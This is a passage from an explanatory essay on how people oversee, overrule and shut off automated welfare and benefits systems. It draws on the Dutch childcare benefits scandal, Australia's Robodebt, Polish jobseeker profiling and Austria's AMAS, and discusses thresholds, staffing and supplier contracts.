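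Some officials saw that things were going wrong. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote a memo concluding that the office had treated one group of affected parents wrongly and advising it to compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo. She had based her conclusion on the files and the law, so an explanation of the risk score would have added little.

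### Call workers who did overrule wrong scores

Staff at an American child welfare hotline did better. They decide which calls need an investigation, with a risk score on the screen. A technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was correct, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval.

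The study used real past decisions, so it can't isolate the cause as clearly as an experiment could. It suggests that staff's access to the calls themselves and the administrative data was an important factor. They had enough information to form their own view without knowing how the model worked, much like the child protection workers in the trial by Grimon and Mills.

The need for a supervisor's approval did not stop the call workers from overruling the system, so paperwork alone probably doesn't explain the Polish figure. The call workers had a strong reason to take the trouble, because a child might be in danger, and they had better information than a counsellor could gather in four minutes.

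Correcting a system takes work that its designers may not have planned for. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) followed caseworkers at a child welfare agency and found that they did extra "repair work" to restore procedures that algorithms had disrupted, under pressure of time and resources. They found a simple tool that tracked a few variables over time more useful than predictions. Ms Kramer's authority could do something similar by showing caseworkers how her declared and registered incomes had changed since last winter, without the estimate.

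### Robodebt: a method that everyone could follow

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a system that was easy to understand. From 2015 the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed, the recipient had to explain why. If the recipient did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the system often divided the annual income equally among the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from that average.

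Simple arithmetic shows why averaging annual income across fortnights fails. Suppose a student earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then has no income for 13 fortnights, during which she claims a benefit. She reports everything correctly. Her annual income is 13,000 dollars, which averages 500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 300 (an invented but typical rule), the system calculates that she was overpaid 100 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for 1,300 dollars, although she owes nothing.

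Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have irregular earnings. Officials knew this, and before Robodebt staff had usually looked for payslips or asked employers, using averaging mainly as a last resort. The scheme removed much of this checking and left recipients to prove the debt wrong.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced the warnings:

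- Late in 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging of this kind did not fit the legislation.
- In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice.
- In August 2018 an outside law firm reached the same view in a draft opinion, and the department never had it finalised.

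The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, as a test case brought by Deanna Amato was about to succeed. The government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt had no valid basis. The decision to stop came almost five years after the first legal warning.

Understanding a system is therefore not enough to stop it. The people with the power to stop Robodebt may not have fully understood it, since the Commission found that officials had left legal problems out of material they gave to ministers. But this was a problem of secrecy between offices. The calculation itself was simple enough for a school pupil to follow, and no technique for explaining algorithms would have made officials pass on the warnings.

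The scheme is equally a problem for anyone who relies on a fresh decision as a safeguard. The tribunal reconsidered individual debts and cancelled some, but it did not publish decisions at that level, and the department treated each defeat as a single case. Individual review worked for people who reached the tribunal, while the system kept sending the same wrong demands to everyone else.

### Which failures an explanation could have prevented

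The four programmes had different faults, and sometimes several at once.

| What went wrong | Main cause | Would explaining individual results have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Polish counsellors left almost every profile unchanged | Workload, and paperwork for each change | Probably not much |
| Polish jobseekers could not contest their profile | Secrecy, and no appeal | Partly, but they also needed somewhere to appeal |
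| Dutch reviewers did not know why a family had a high score | Opacity | Yes |
| Dutch parents had to repay a whole year's benefit | A harsh reading of the law | No |
| Australia demanded money that people did not owe | An unlawful method and ignored warnings | No, the method was already clear |

I would not conclude much from the number of rows, because lawyers and journalists chose these programmes for their failures. A system whose staff quietly corrected its mistakes would be unlikely to appear among them.

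Opacity also delays the discovery of errors, an effect the table doesn't include. Outsiders could use a pocket calculator to show that Robodebt was wrong, but Polish campaigners first had to go to court to obtain the algorithm.

### Who may order a shut-off

The officials who handled the files did not stop the system in any of these countries. A constitutional court ended the Polish system, and a data protection authority ended the Austrian one. The Dutch benefits office took its model out of use in July 2020, the same month the Dutch data protection authority issued its findings. The Australian government stopped its system in response to a lawsuit.

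Even where the law lets employees switch a system off, as the ITEG does, a caseworker who has seen three odd refusals is unlikely to halt payments for a whole state. An authority could make the decision easier by setting a threshold in advance. For example, it could check 200 refusals a month and require the head of department to stop automatic refusals if more than six are wrong. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues for continuous assessment of whether human control works, including how well the reviewers perform. The monthly sample could also be used for that assessment.

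### Pending cases and past decisions

Suppose Ms Kramer's authority stops its income model on 10 January, with 1,200 applications waiting, 300 refusals finished but not yet sent, and 10,000 decisions already issued. Caseworkers take over the waiting applications. The authority can hold back the 300 refusals, which have not yet taken effect. The 10,000 issued decisions remain binding, so somebody has to find and withdraw the wrong ones.

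Correcting the effects of a system's past decisions can be a far larger task than shutting it off. In May 2020 the Australian government announced that it would repay 721 million dollars for about 470,000 debts. In Poland, the operative part of the Constitutional Tribunal's judgment contains no instructions about people who had already missed out on a programme because of their profile.

An authority that stops using a model also has to find out where the results went, because risk scores can remain in a spreadsheet or another department's files long afterwards. The Dutch model had been out of use for more than two years when the government commissioned the accountancy firm PwC, in October 2022, to establish whether anyone had used it for more than selecting applications for manual review. The junior minister responsible reported to parliament on that inquiry the following June (Staatssecretaris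 van Financiën, 2023).

Deleting a stopped system carries its own risks. The Austrian ban covered storing the data as well as using it, so in autumn 2020 the AMS deleted everything it had developed for AMAS. Its head, Johannes Kopf, put the loss at around 2.5 million euros, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. If a system has already decided real cases, deleting it would also destroy the evidence people need to challenge decisions about them. The authority could instead lock away the model and its logs and allow access only for reviews and courts, as far as data protection law permits.

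AMAS is also a recent example of a final withdrawal. After the AMS won in court in September 2025, Kopf said it would not revive the system, because too much time had passed and one would now probably use AI instead of regression. PPC Land reports that a voluntary pilot had continued during the litigation, but this is hard to reconcile with the AMS's account of the deletion. The temporary ban had a permanent effect even though the authority that imposed it lost in court. That is a reason to decide such cases quickly, and perhaps to order a pause that preserves the system while judges examine it.

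Dutch fraud profiling may be the next system to be stopped. On 8 May 2026, a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026) reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven profiling, citing discrimination risks. It is unclear whether any authority has followed this recommendation.

### Enough people to take over

An authority can realistically shut off a system only if it has enough staff to do the work by hand. If a caseworker can decide 20 heating grant applications a day, 10,000 applications would take 500 working days. A team of 25 would finish in four weeks. If the authority had cut the team to five after introducing the model, they would need 100 working days, or about five months, and would finish after the winter.

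The authority could reduce the workload by letting the system continue to approve applications and sending only the proposed refusals to staff. The team of five would review the 2,000 refusals among the 10,000 applications in 20 working days. Some people would wrongly receive a grant, but that usually does less harm than leaving someone in an unheated flat. This approach would be wrong if the model's fault were that it approved too many applications.

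Caseworkers who joined after the system's launch may never have worked out an income from payslips and tax assessments. An authority could have each caseworker decide a few applications a week without the system. This would maintain the skill, and the authority could also use the results to check the model.

### Contracts that get in the way

A supplier's contract can make it slow or expensive to shut a system off, even if the law allows a shut-off at any time. If the supplier hosts the case files on the same platform as the model, ending the service could leave staff without access to the applications they are supposed to take over. If only the supplier can disable automatic refusals, the authority has to wait for a technician while more refusal letters go out.

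NEGZ's *Nach SCHUFA und AMS-Algorithmus* summarises the ITEG's shut-off rule as "no lock-in". To achieve that, the authority would have to settle several points before it signs:

- Its own staff can stop automatic decisions without the supplier's consent.
- They keep access to all case files afterwards, in a format that other software can read.
- The supplier preserves the version of the model behind past decisions and helps to rerun it.
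- Fees fall when the authority stops using the system.

Fees can delay a shut-off, because a manager who has to pay the supplier's full annual price as well as overtime for caseworkers has a good reason to wait for one more month of error figures.
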